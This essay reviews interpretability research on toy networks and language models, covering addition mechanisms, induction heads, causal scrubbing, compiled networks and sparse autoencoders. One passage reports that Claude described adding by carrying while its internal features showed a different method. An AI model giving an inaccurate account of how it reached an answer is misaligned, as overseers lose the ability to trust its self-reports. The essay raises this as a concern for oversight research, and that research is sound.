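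ARC has worked longest on networks that read a list one number at a time and report the position of the second-largest number. The simplest reads two numbers and has 10 weights. ARC showed that the difference between its two output scores follows a simple formula in each of several regions, and checked the regions one by one. Specifying the signs and rough sizes of the weights takes 14 bits. Four comparisons between coefficients take another 4, and two near-equalities take about 22. ARC considers the total of 40 bits plausible for a full understanding. The explanation predicts one error in about 13,000 inputs, very close to the measured rate.

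The network with 32 weights takes three numbers as input and is correct 98.5% of the time. Even for a network this small, checking every region would take too many bits, so ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the work. The estimate was roughly as efficient as sampling, but ARC is less sure that it amounts to a full understanding.

The network with 432 weights reads ten numbers, has 16 neurons and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out what five of the neurons approximately do. One stores the largest number before the latest one, and another stores how much the latest exceeds it. If the list starts with 3 and 5, these neurons hold 3 and 2 after the second number. A third measures how far the latest number falls short of the largest so far, and the other two make the same comparison with one earlier number left out. This is useful because when the largest number is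 left out, the second-largest becomes the maximum.

ARC developed this idea into a hand-built network with 22 neurons that is right 99% of the time, but it could not match most of the trained network's neurons to those in its design. Most of the remaining 11 neurons have too many strong connections to separate into neat parts, and the small errors in the approximations add up. ARC therefore knows a good way to do the task and part of how the trained network does it, but has no adequate estimate of the trained network's accuracy. It says that matching random sampling on this network would be a major research breakthrough.

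The modular addition network has about 500 times as many weights as the ARC network, but Nanda and colleagues explained most of what it does in terms of five frequencies. This is partly because ARC asks for more than they did. Modular addition is also an unusually regular task, in which every number plays the same role, and the network's weights reflect this. The number of weights is so poor a guide to how hard a network is to explain that success on modular addition is weak evidence that even much smaller networks can be explained. ARC's networks are not a fair sample either, because ARC released them as challenging test cases.

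ARC thinks that researchers who hope to understand networks completely have put too little effort into slightly complex models, relative to the effort spent partly understanding extremely complex ones, but it does not conclude that people should stop studying toy models. It thinks explaining a few hundred weights probably has to become easy before anyone can fully explain billions.

Some people have taken up ARC's challenge online. One found that several neurons closely follow a simple formula based on the two largest numbers so far and how long ago the largest appeared, but said this was far from a complete explanation by ARC's standards. Another worked out which neurons are active at each step, which reduces the rest of the calculation to matrix multiplication, but didn't claim to have met the challenge either.

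## Which toy findings were later found in language models

A toy model would clearly have been useful if researchers discovered something in it and then found the same thing in a language model that people use. More than a year before the studies described below, Nanda called modular addition "weird" in his list of open problems and guessed that none of its Fourier results would carry over to other problems, although some insights and the underlying mindset would.

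The first half of this forecast is easy to test because a single counterexample would refute it, but the second half is so loose that hardly anything could. The forecast was still sensible, since the rotation method relies on numbers wrapping around a circle, and ordinary sums don't wrap around.

But adding decimal numbers involves smaller sums that do wrap around. The last digit of 36 + 59 depends only on the 6 and the 9, which add up to 15 and leave a 5, so finding it is addition modulo 10. Working out whether the total is odd or even is addition modulo 2. Representing numbers on circles might therefore be useful in a network that reads and writes decimal numbers.

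### Waves in ordinary addition

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024), Zhou, Fu and colleagues took GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI language model with about 1.5 billion weights, and trained it further on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", using numbers up to 260. It then answered 99.7% of unseen questions correctly. They converted the output of each attention and MLP layer into scores for the possible answers, then used a Fourier transform to split the scores into waves. A few waves stood out, including short ones that repeated about every 2, 2.5, 5 or 10 numbers and long ones that stretched over much of the range.

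For 15 + 93, a wave that repeats every 2 numbers raises the score of every even candidate. One that repeats every 10 raises every candidate that ends in 8, and the long waves raise all the numbers near 108. No single wave is enough to determine the answer, but their sum is highest at 108.

The researchers then removed either the long or the short waves from different parts of the model and measured its accuracy.

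| Waves removed | From attention and MLPs | From attention only | From MLPs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 5.9% | 99.1% | 35.9% |
| Short | 27.1% | 78.4% | 98.1% |

The MLPs mainly estimate the size of the answer, while most of the computation of its last digit happens in the attention layers. The model's mistakes fit this division. When the long waves were removed from the MLPs, the model tended to be off by 10, 50 or 100 but got the last digit right. When the short waves were removed from the attention layers, it missed by less than 6.

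Fourier features do occur outside modular addition, so the first half of Nanda's forecast was wrong. But GPT-2-XL only partly resembles his network, which had no estimate of size because size has no meaning in modular arithmetic. His network's frequencies also varied with its random starting weights, whereas the short waves in GPT-2-XL all fit a whole number of times into 10.

Zhou and colleagues also trained a network with the same design from scratch on addition alone. It reached 94.4% accuracy, its wrong answers were often off by one, and it had no Fourier features. A smaller version of GPT-2 got only 54% when they trained it from scratch, but 100% when they gave it the number embeddings of a pretrained model and kept those fixed. Someone who had studied ordinary addition with the usual toy approach, by training a network on addition alone, might therefore have wrongly concluded that language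 models add without Fourier features.

Researchers studying addition in toy models might have reached different conclusions depending on how they wrote the numbers. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that a network trained from scratch on addition develops circles if each number takes up several tokens, because every token of the answer is then a sum modulo 1,000. If each number is a single token, several strategies work, and which one the network learns depends on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights. The same study describes Fourier structure as universal in the number embeddings of language models.

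Zhou and colleagues found similar waves in two other models, GPT-J and Phi-2, without any extra training. They could not look inside GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, but noticed that these models' wrong answers were always off by a multiple of 10. This is weak evidence for waves, because forgetting to carry a one also produces errors that are multiples of 10.

### Numbers on a helix

The closest match to the toy result is in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025). They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, which have between 6 and 8 billion weights, on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right, respectively.

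Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed that these models represent a number by its position along a straight line and around four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. Moving forward while circling traces a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. Describing the position takes nine values, one for the line and two for each circle, while GPT-J's activations at each token consist of 4,096.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, researchers gave it one sum and swapped in activations from another. For example, if the model is working on 20 + 59 and they replace its activations for 20 with those for 36, the score for 95 should rise. At the layer where the swap worked best, the real activations raised the new answer's score by 8.34 on average, and activations rebuilt from the helix raised it by 7.21. Nine dimensions chosen by principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way to keep as much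 of the variation as possible, raised it by 6.13, and a nine-term polynomial raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect, so the helix's result is not just due to nine adjustable terms being able to fit anything.

The helix did less well on some other tasks, performing worse than PCA for multiplying by 1.5, whole-number division and solving x − a = 0. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models may also represent numbers in ways the helix leaves out.

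The researchers also traced the computation through GPT-J. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for the two numbers to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and later MLPs convert that into an answer. About 1% of the model's neurons were enough to get 80% of the sums right. When the researchers replaced those neurons' inputs with formulas combining waves and straight lines, the model kept roughly three quarters of that performance.

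Kantamneni and Tegmark call this method the Clock and credit Nanda and colleagues with it. They could not determine how the MLPs combine two helices into one, though they suspect the MLPs use trigonometric identities. This step distinguishes the Clock, in which the network multiplies, from the Pizza, in which it averages. There is good evidence that language models represent numbers much as the toy network did, but rather less that they add them in the same way. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that the Clock could be one of several methods the models use. The helix for the sum also mattered less in Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of their three models.

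### A bag of heuristics

A few months earlier, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had studied two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with two versions of Llama 3, and reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, they argue that the models do arithmetic with a large collection of simple rules, each of which nudges the answer in the right direction, rather than with a single method.

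The researchers first looked for the parts of Llama3-8B that matter for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. A circuit of a few attention heads and most of the MLPs accounted for 96% of the model's performance on problems it normally gets right. In each of the later MLPs, about 200 neurons (1.5%) were enough.

They then plotted which problems made each of these neurons fire. For example, one neuron fires on subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, this neuron and many others that respond to different properties of the problem each add a little to the score of 158, and together they make it the highest. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) lists five types of rule: ranges, remainders, digit patterns, problems in which both numbers are equal, and the promotion of a small set of results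 in division.

Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91% of the important neurons into their categories. The standard was fairly generous, since a neuron counted if the problems that activated it most overlapped by more than 60% with those the rule covers. The ablations are better evidence. Switching off all the neurons for one rule reduced accuracy on the problems it applies to by an average of 29%, from a starting level of about 95%, and reduced it less on other problems. On problems the model got wrong, the applicable neurons did less to raise the score of the right answer. The researchers had suspected that too few rules applied to these problems, but they had more applicable neurons on average than the problems the model got right.

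In 2025, Anthropic found a similar mechanism in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a different method. Its researchers trained a second network to imitate the model's MLPs using features that are easier for people to interpret, then traced how these features influence one another. When Claude adds 36 and 59, one group of features estimates that the total is near 92. Another responds to a number ending in 6 being added to one ending in 9, and promotes answers that end in 5. Together they point to 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. This works as long as the estimate is off by less than 5.

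The feature for 6 plus 9 also turned up in texts that contain no sums. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps Claude predict the publication year, because the year before the journal started was 1959, and 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998. They could not have found this reuse by studying a network that only does addition.

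### One mechanism or several

The four studies agree more than their titles suggest. Zhou et al. and Anthropic both describe models estimating size roughly and computing the last digit exactly. The helix contains the information needed for both, and many of the heuristics do one or the other.

A single neuron can turn a wave into a heuristic. For example, a wave that repeats every 10 numbers might peak at 1 when a sum ends in 5, fall to 0.81 when it ends in 4 or 6, and be lower for all other sums. A neuron that subtracts 0.9 from this wave and applies ReLU has a positive output only when the sum ends in 5. Kantamneni and Tegmark could accurately describe this neuron as reading a circle, and Nikankin and colleagues could just as accurately describe it as applying a rule about remainders.

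Some disagreement remains about how language models add. Nikankin and colleagues regard Fourier features as only part of the mechanism. Anthropic's researchers saw features in Claude that resembled both accounts, but some of the important ones respond to numbers that start with particular digits, such as 95, and waves do not describe these well. It is also unclear whether any of this should be called an algorithm. GPT-J gets a fifth of two-digit sums wrong, which suggests that it does not use a method that works for every pair of numbers, though a correct method running on noisy activations could also make such errors.

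These studies each measure something different, so it is hard to say how much of the models' behaviour they leave unexplained. The 96% that Nikankin and colleagues report mostly shows that they found the parts that matter, which include most of the MLPs. The helix recovers 86% of the effect of the real activations, but only for one step of the calculation, and nobody has isolated the next step. Anthropic's imitation network reproduced Claude's activations with an error of about 22% on ordinary text, so its diagrams omit some of the computation.

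*Close enough?* (2026), an October paper on multiplication errors, describes work in which separate circuits produce the units, tens and hundreds, even in some models that read a three-digit number as one token. It also describes a model of ten-digit addition in which answers tend to be off by one because noise pushes a carry across a digit boundary. Nobody has yet combined the waves, the helix, the heuristics and the digit circuits into one account.

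### Days, months and hours

In 2024, Engels and colleagues reported that some language models represent the days of the week and the months of the year as points on a circle. Two of the researchers, Eric Michaud and Max Tegmark, had worked on *Omnigrok*, so they knew the toy results well. Days and months repeat in a cycle, though, so a circle is an obvious shape to look for, and someone who had never heard of grokking might have tried it.

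Calendar arithmetic is also a much closer test of the toy result than ordinary addition, because finding the month seven months after October is modular addition. Nanda's network would start at October on a circle of twelve points, rotate seven places and arrive at May, without ever representing the sum, 17.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) examined how Llama-3.1-8B handles addition questions about hours, days and months. When a question about months requires adding 10 and 7, the model first adds them as ordinary decimal numbers, using Fourier features, and gets 17. It then maps 17 to the fifth month. The addition step is the same for all three kinds of question, and the researchers traced it to 28 neurons that write to Fourier features with different periods.

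This makes sense for a language model, which has to be able to add anyway and can reuse that ability, whereas a toy model has no such ability to reuse. The result comes from a single model, and the researchers do not assume that others work the same way. If the result holds up, Nanda's forecast was wrong in an odd way. The waves carried over to ordinary addition, where he had less reason to expect them, but the one-step method did not carry over to the problem most like his own.

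### Induction heads

The best-known mechanism found first in small models and later in large ones is a pair of attention heads that continues repeated text. Researchers at Anthropic, including Nanda, discovered it in 2021 while studying transformers with two layers of attention and no MLPs. If a passage mentions Harry Potter and the word "Harry" comes up again later, the pair makes "Potter" more likely as the next word.

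The mechanism works in two steps. A head in the first layer copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position of "Potter" carries a record that "Harry" came before. Trott measured how this kind of head develops in the Pythia models. When the model reaches the second "Harry", a head in the next layer, called an induction head, attends to the position with the matching record and raises the score of "Potter" as the next token. The mechanism doesn't depend on what the words mean, so it also works on names the model has never seen and on random strings.

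In 2022, Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic reported induction heads in models with up to 13 billion weights. They linked these heads to in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier parts of a text to predict later ones. Their evidence for this link was causal in small attention-only models but mostly correlational in large ones. Nanda wrote that he and his colleagues had found induction heads in every model they looked at, and that knowing about them had helped researchers work out the circuit that completes sentences about John and Mary in GPT-2 small. A finding from a tiny model therefore helped explain a larger one, as defenders of toy-model research hope such findings will.

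Barez and colleagues list induction heads next to modular arithmetic in their history of the field, but the two findings come from different kinds of toy model. Researchers discovered induction heads in small language models that learned from ordinary text, as large models do, so universality applies to these models directly. The researchers simplified the network but did not choose a task with a known answer, so they had to find out what the network had learned to do. Casper thought algorithmic tasks fail to provide this kind of practice.

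Induction heads are therefore good evidence that studying small networks is useful, but little evidence that studying modular addition is. Nanda's list of open problems puts these two kinds of research in separate categories. He thought the lessons from toy language models probably carried over to larger models well enough to justify significant work, as long as people tested whether they carried over.

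### Whether researchers needed the toy models

A finding can appear in both a toy model and a large one even if the toy result didn't help anyone find it in the large model. Nobody can test whether researchers would have found it without the toy work, but the papers give some idea of where each search started.

| Finding in language models | Did a toy result guide the search? | Would researchers have found it anyway? |
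|---|---|---|
| Waves in addition | Partly | Probably |
| Numbers on a helix, combined by a Clock | Yes | The helix perhaps, the Clock probably not so soon |
| Heuristics for arithmetic | No | Yes |
| Features for size and last digit in Claude | No | Yes |
| Circles for days and months | Probably | Probably |
| Induction heads | Yes, from toy language models | Probably, but later |

The toy result helped Kantamneni and Tegmark most. It led them to look for a representation of the sum with the same shape as those of the two numbers, which became central to their account. Zhou and colleagues also cite the toy results, but the repeating pattern is easy to see in their charts of the model's scores, and Fourier features had long been familiar from image networks.

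Anthropic's work is the best evidence that the toy results were not necessary. Its researchers used a method that did not look for waves or circles in particular, and still found features for the last digit and the approximate size. They compared these with the helix afterwards. Nikankin and colleagues also did not start from the toy results, and mention modular addition mainly to say that it was unclear whether results from such specialised networks extend to general-purpose models. On this evidence, the algorithmic toy models probably led to some of the findings a year or two sooner at most, and the rest would have been much the same without them.

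The safety value of these findings is more doubtful. A model that adds by rotation is no more or less dangerous than one that adds in columns, although Kantamneni and Tegmark write that understanding a model's algorithms is important for safe AI. Induction heads matter more because they may contribute to how models learn from a prompt, but this is only background knowledge for other work.

The result most relevant to safety is that Claude gave a wrong account of its own arithmetic. When Anthropic asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, but its internal features showed no sign of this method. Claude had learned to explain addition from texts in which people describe the method they learned at school, and had learned a different way to do it. This is worrying for anyone who hopes to check an AI system by asking it to explain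 itself. The researchers could not have discovered it in a toy network, because no toy network can answer questions.

### Findings that did not carry over

Researchers have looked for some parts of the toy results in language models without finding them. These include the one-step method for months, the trigonometric identities in GPT-J, and the sudden change that first made grokking interesting. Nikankin and colleagues followed Pythia-6.9B from step 23,000 of its training to step 143,000. The heuristics built up gradually, and the researchers saw no sign that they had replaced an earlier method, whereas Nanda's network memorised first and switched to rotation later. This is not conclusive, because Pythia was already good at arithmetic by step 23,000, and the researchers would have missed a quick change before then. But a language model also sees most of its text only once or a few times,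 so it has much less opportunity to memorise a small set of sums and then abandon the memorised answers.

No one seems to have published a search in a large language model for some other toy findings, such as the coset structure of the shuffling networks or the bracket network's method of reading from right to left and tracking proportions. The reason may be that researchers have no obvious behaviour to start from. Language models do plenty of decimal addition, so researchers could examine how they do it. Few texts require anyone to combine two shuffles of five objects, so a researcher would first have to find something that the model uses the toy circuit for.

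## What toy networks contributed to methods

Toy models might still be useful for developing and testing methods, even if they led to few findings about language models. A commenter on Casper's series argued that toy problems take few resources to work on and isolate one part of a difficulty at a time, and that researchers can always discard a solution that doesn't scale. In reply to a similar argument, Casper accepted that toy problems have helped other sciences, but saw no clear trend towards competitive engineering work after six years of research on circuits.

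### Nanda's four steps

Nanda's strategy for research on toy models has four steps: simplify the setting, reverse-engineer the network, work out which lessons should hold elsewhere, and check them on other cases. A researcher who stops after the second step has explained a network that nobody uses, so the defence of toy models depends heavily on the final check. Nanda sets a loose standard for this check, accepting larger models and different tasks but also different random starting weights and earlier points in the same training run. Repeating a result with new starting weights shows that it was not a fluke, but provides little evidence about large networks.

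No one seems to have counted how often researchers carry out the fourth step, but the five toy models compared earlier give a rough idea.

| What the network does | Checked on other small networks? | Checked on language models? |
|---|---|---|
| Adds modulo 113 | Yes | Yes, by other teams |
| Combines elements of a group | Yes | Apparently not |
| Classifies strings of brackets | Apparently not | Apparently not |
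| Finds the maximum of a list | Yes | Apparently not |
| Compresses and recovers a list of numbers | Yes | Yes, indirectly |

Researchers usually did the easier half of the step. This matters less for the bracket and list-maximum networks, because the researchers who studied them mainly wanted to try out a method. For a method, the equivalent of the fourth step is to use it on a different kind of network, as Redwood's researchers did when they also applied causal scrubbing to a small language model.

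### Scrubbing the bracket network

Causal scrubbing tests an explanation by replacing everything that shouldn't matter if the explanation is correct. Redwood's explanation of the bracket network was that three attention heads determine the answer. Two of them indicate whether the string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the third indicates whether every opening bracket is closed later.

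Suppose the researchers want the network's answer for "())(", which has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but ends with an unclosed one. They can give the first two heads any other strings with equal numbers, such as "()()", the third head any string with an unclosed bracket, such as "(((", and the rest of the network a random string. If the explanation is right, the network should still answer "unbalanced", even though no part of it received "())(".

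The researchers repeated this for 2,000 strings and converted the resulting loss into a score, where 100% is the intact network's loss (0.0003) and 0% is the loss from randomly shuffling the answers (4.30).

| Explanation | Loss | Score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three heads and two tests | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| The same, plus a check on the first bracket | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| The same, plus how the heads get their information | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |

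A score of 72% is worse than guessing from the base rate. Only 26% of the strings were balanced, and always giving a 26% chance of balance, whatever the string, would produce a loss of 0.573, or a score of about 87%. The most detailed explanation scores below this, and the simplest scores only slightly above it. The explanations still capture something real, since the scrubbed network was right at least 82% of the time, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced". The network's loss is high because it often assigned very high probability to the wrong answer.

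The score could also rise for bad reasons. At one point the researchers made their claim about the third head more specific, saying that only three of the components feeding into it matter. A more specific claim should be harder to satisfy, but the score rose from 77% to 84%. The new claim allowed them to take each component's activations from a different string, which diluted misleading signals that a single string would have carried. The researchers did not accept the improvement as genuine, and suggested letting an adversary choose among the replacements that an explanation permits.

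A few months later, a researcher at Redwood Research wrote that they most regretted thinking they knew how to interpret the numbers from causal scrubbing. The bracket network was useful here, even though few people care about its task. It was small and the team already had a good idea of how it worked, so they could trace a suspicious score to its cause.

### Networks with a built-in answer

Redwood's researchers had a good idea of how the network worked but weren't certain, so a low score could mean that either the explanation or the test was wrong. To tell which, researchers need ground truth, an answer they know independently of the method they are testing. One way to get it is to build the network themselves.

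*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. One example program computes, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For "xacx", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. In the compiled network, an MLP marks each "x" with a 1 and every other letter with a 0, and an attention head then averages the marks. Lindner and colleagues compared interpretability research without networks whose workings are known to inventing a microscope lens without ever pointing it at a familiar shape.

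Unlike trained networks, compiled networks have mostly zero weights and give each variable in the program its own dimensions. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by training them to use a smaller residual stream. The letter-counting network worked just as well with 6 dimensions as with its original 14. A network that sorts numbers also stayed almost perfectly accurate when compressed, but its activations no longer matched those of the original. It seemed to store each number's place in the sorted list as a single quantity instead of as one of several categories. Even this limited training was enough that the original program no longer reliably described how the network worked.

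In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) found a way to train a network while keeping it close to a known program. They assign each step of the program to a part of the network, then repeatedly swap activations between inputs during training. If they swap a part assigned to a step, such as marking each "x", the network's answer should change exactly as the program's would. If they swap a part with no assigned step, the answer should stay the same. An earlier training method left out the second requirement, and parts outside the intended circuit influenced the answer.

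The collection has 86 networks. One implements a simplified version of the circuit that Wang and colleagues found for sentences about John and Mary, and the others run small programs. Gupta and colleagues used 16 of them to compare five methods that search for circuits automatically. ACDC, which removes connections and measures the effect, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which uses gradients to learn which parts to keep. (A gradient measures how much the output would respond to a very small change inside the network.) An earlier comparison, which relied mostly on circuits that people had found by hand, had not shown which of the two was better. Edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of each connection from gradients, did poorly, but a refined version did about as well as ACDC.

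These results would be hard to get from language models, where nobody knows the right answer. However, a method's score on an artificial network depends partly on how the network was built. Gupta and colleagues noticed that the gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks until they passed every swapping test. The small gradients could explain why two gradient-based methods did badly, and those methods might do better on a network trained in the ordinary way.

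Tiny gradients may make these small networks harder for some methods, which weakens Gupta and colleagues' claim that their benchmark is a worst-case analysis, meaning that a method that fails on it will not give faithful results on leading language models. That would follow if the small networks were easier in every respect. Lindner and colleagues are more careful about what success shows than about what failure shows, and call evaluations on compiled networks "a minimum bar rather than a full validation of a technique".

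Researchers can't completely avoid this problem, because they don't know what a realistic, ordinarily trained network has learned, and forcing a network to follow a program tells them roughly what it does but may make it peculiar. Gupta and colleagues checked their networks for realism and found that the weights they examined were distributed much like those of an ordinary network. ACDC also behaved more like it does on ordinary networks when run on theirs than when run on compiled ones. But a ranking would be more convincing if it came out the same on networks built in several different ways.

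### From superposition to sparse autoencoders

The strongest argument for toy models as a source of methods starts with superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) trained small networks to compress and recover lists of numbers, called features. This can work if most features are zero most of the time.

Suppose a network has to store two features, x and y, as a single number h. It can store h = x − y, then recover x as ReLU(h) and y as ReLU(−h). If x is 0.8 and y is 0, then h is 0.8 and the network recovers both exactly. If x is 0.8 and y is 0.5, then h is 0.3 and the network wrongly recovers 0.3 and 0. But if each feature is active 5% of the time, independently of the other, both are active only 0.25% of the time, so the network can store two features in one dimension and rarely make this error.

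Elhage and colleagues found pairs of features represented in opposite directions in their networks, along with more complicated arrangements. With 20 features and five dimensions, a network represented only the five most important features when all of them were always active, and more as they became rarer. Because this superposition makes single neurons hard to interpret, they proposed several ways to deal with it, including searching a trained network's activations for directions that correspond to features, with more directions than the network has dimensions.

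Researchers at Conjecture, an AI safety company, soon tried this on artificial activations. They used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. If a is a list of activations, the SAE computes

f = ReLU(Ea + b)

â = Df

where E, b and D are weights that it learns. The list f has an entry for each feature in the dictionary, and the dictionary can be much larger than the number of activations. Training minimises

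(size of a − â)² + λ × (sum of the entries of f)

so the SAE has to reconstruct the activations while keeping most of the features at or near zero. A larger λ makes it use fewer features.

Conjecture's researchers had generated the activations from features of their own, so they could check the result. For each true feature, they found the most similar feature in the SAE's dictionary, then averaged the similarities. They were surprised that the SAE, a very simple method, recovered the true features. At first, it worked much less well on a language model. By early 2023, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge reported more encouraging results in *Minor sparse coding update*, from a tiny language model with six layers and 64 neurons in the layer they studied.

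In 2023, Anthropic's researchers also applied SAEs to a one-layer language model with 512 neurons, using activations from 8 billion data points and dictionaries of between 512 and about 131,000 features. Many of the features were much easier to interpret than the neurons. In 2024, they trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with dictionaries of up to 34 million features. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers turned it up very high, Claude claimed to be the bridge. Around this time, scaling SAEs to larger models was also one of the two main goals of Google DeepMind's interpretability team.

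In less than two years, the research had moved from synthetic data to a commercial model. At that point, this progress seemed to show that toy models were very useful.

### The practical tests of 2025

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers could not check these SAEs against them, as Conjecture had done with the first ones. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead tested SAEs on a practical task, reasoning that if SAEs were going to help with ambitious goals, they should already make something new possible.

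The task was to detect when a user wants help with something harmful, based on the activations of Gemma 2 9B, a chat model from Google. The rival method was a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight learned from labelled examples and adds up the results. The training set had 4,046 examples. A harder test set had 3,850, with prompts from different sources and jailbreaks (text added to a request to stop a model from refusing it) that the probes had not trained on. Some harmless prompts contained harmful text, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

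SAEs did worse than a linear probe on the harder test, although the researchers had expected them to do well. They thought a probe limited to a few meaningful features would be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training data. The linear probe did almost perfectly on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts, scoring above 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones, where 1 means that every harmful prompt ranks above every harmless one. A probe using a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. One using about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

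The SAE also lost relevant information. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations scored 0.0018 lower on familiar prompts and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones.

SAEs did help in one way, by revealing an accidental difference between the two kinds of training prompt. A feature that seemed to respond to question marks separated them suspiciously well, because all the questions in the original data happened to be harmless. The researchers removed this and other accidental differences before comparing the methods, which probably helped the linear probe as well.

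*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE probes with simple alternatives on many datasets and also found no consistent advantage. Simpler methods even matched the SAEs' success at spotting accidental patterns. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team wrote that they were repeatedly misled by promising results, which disappeared once they looked hard for a strong baseline, the simpler method that a new one has to beat. Nanda was a co-author of both studies.

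Smith and colleagues gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority and speculated that the field had invested too much in them. They still expected SAEs to help with exploring unexplained behaviour. One task is limited evidence, and that task, detecting harmful intent, may not suit SAEs. But the researchers argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, tasks on which they beat the alternatives should be easier to find.

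### Did the toy mislead the field?

Critics can argue that the superposition toy misled researchers. Its artificial data consisted of a fixed list of independent features, each usually zero and each with its own direction. An SAE is designed to find this structure, so its success on such data could not show that language models contain it too. Smith and colleagues say it is unclear whether a language model has any "true concepts" of this kind. Some of its concepts, such as days and months, which lie on circles, also seem to need more than one direction. In this respect, the modular addition network, with its numbers on a circle, was a better guide to language models than the simplest superposition toy.

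However, Elhage and colleagues had warned that it was very unclear what would generalise from toy models to real networks, and within months researchers were training SAEs on small language models. The comparison with simple methods came late, although anyone who had an SAE for a language model in 2023 could have trained a linear probe on the same activations for very little money. The toy model probably made researchers too hopeful, but it did not stop them from making that comparison sooner.

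The cause of the negative results is also unclear. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the model's concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would perform poorly. Or the right features may exist, and the SAE may have failed to learn them. Smith and colleagues suspect a mixture of causes but cannot separate them in a language model.

More realistic artificial data can help with this. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) is a benchmark of synthetic activations with known features, and SAEs fail on it in several of the ways that they fail on language models. For example, their probes do poorly, and better reconstruction of the activations does not necessarily mean better features. The benchmark also exposed a new problem with matching pursuit SAEs, which choose features more flexibly. They can improve their reconstructions by exploiting the noise that superposition creates, without learning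 the true features, so reconstruction alone can give a false impression of progress.

This supports the defenders of toy models, because researchers can see such a failure directly only when they know the true features. But it also suggests that the early toy models were too easy. Conjecture's data had some correlations between features, but an Anthropic researcher commented at the time that his team had tried only uncorrelated, equally common features. With harder artificial data, researchers might have found some of these weaknesses before training SAEs with millions of features.

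*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) also used a version of the original toy model, with 1,000 features, to study how a network's performance depends on its size. More common features tended to be better represented, and changing the weight decay reliably increased or reduced superposition. Whether or not SAEs prove useful, researchers still have a simple system in which they can control superposition, which they can't easily do in a language model.

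### Splitting weights instead of activations

An SAE describes a network's activations but gives little information about the weights that produce them. Sharkey and colleagues point out that networks do not divide naturally into neurons, attention heads or layers, since one neuron can have several roles and one computation can span several layers. In 2025, Braun, Sharkey and others introduced parameter decomposition, an attempt to split a network's weights into meaningful parts.

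The method splits a network's weights into components and trains them to meet three conditions. The components must add up to the original weights, the network should need only a few of them for any given input, and each should be as simple as possible. In the modular addition network, one might hope for a separate component for each frequency.

The researchers first tried the method on toy networks, including the superposition toy, where each feature should get its own component. It recovered the expected components, but it needed a lot of compute and was sensitive to its settings. A revised version later that year was more robust and worked on slightly larger toys. By the end of 2025, other researchers had adapted it to transformers and tried it on GPT-2 small, where they found components related to sports such as golf and basketball.

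GPT-2 small has about 124 million weights, so work on it goes beyond toy networks, though GPT-3 is more than a thousand times larger. Sparse autoencoders also looked promising in 2023 because they found recognisable features. Comparing a method with simple ones on a practical task would be more informative than looking for such features, and researchers could do this long before they try the method on a commercial model.

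### Fruit flies and microprocessors

Defenders of toy models often compare them to the simple systems that other sciences study, such as the fruit fly in genetics. The comparison is fair only if the simple system shares the relevant mechanism with the system people care about. Flies and humans share many genes because they have a common ancestor, and biologists can test whether a gene does a similar job in different animals. In 1995, researchers activated a mouse eye-development gene in parts of a fly where eyes don't normally grow. Extra fly eyes grew there, so the gene's role in starting eye development had survived hundreds of millions of years of separate evolution.

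A toy model and a language model have no common ancestor, as a fly and a human do. They may have similar designs, and training may push them towards similar solutions, but these are much weaker grounds than common ancestry for expecting a shared mechanism. A shared mechanism is also harder to check for. A geneticist who finds an interesting gene in a fly can search the human genome for a similar sequence before knowing what it does in people. Interpretability researchers can read every weight of an open language model, but they have no equally general way to search those weights for a circuit they found in a toy model. Kantamneni and Tegmark could test for a helix in GPT-J because they knew which inputs to use and what shape to look for.

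Testing a method requires less similarity between the toy system and the real one. Neuroscientists once applied some of their field's standard techniques to the 6502, a 1970s microprocessor whose design is completely known. For example, they removed parts of the chip to see what stopped working, much as interpretability researchers ablate parts of a network. The techniques produced plausible accounts that missed how the processor works. A microprocessor is very unlike a brain, so this does not prove that the techniques fail on brains. But it does show that they can produce a convincing but wrong account, and nobody could have been sure of that without a system whose workings they already knew.

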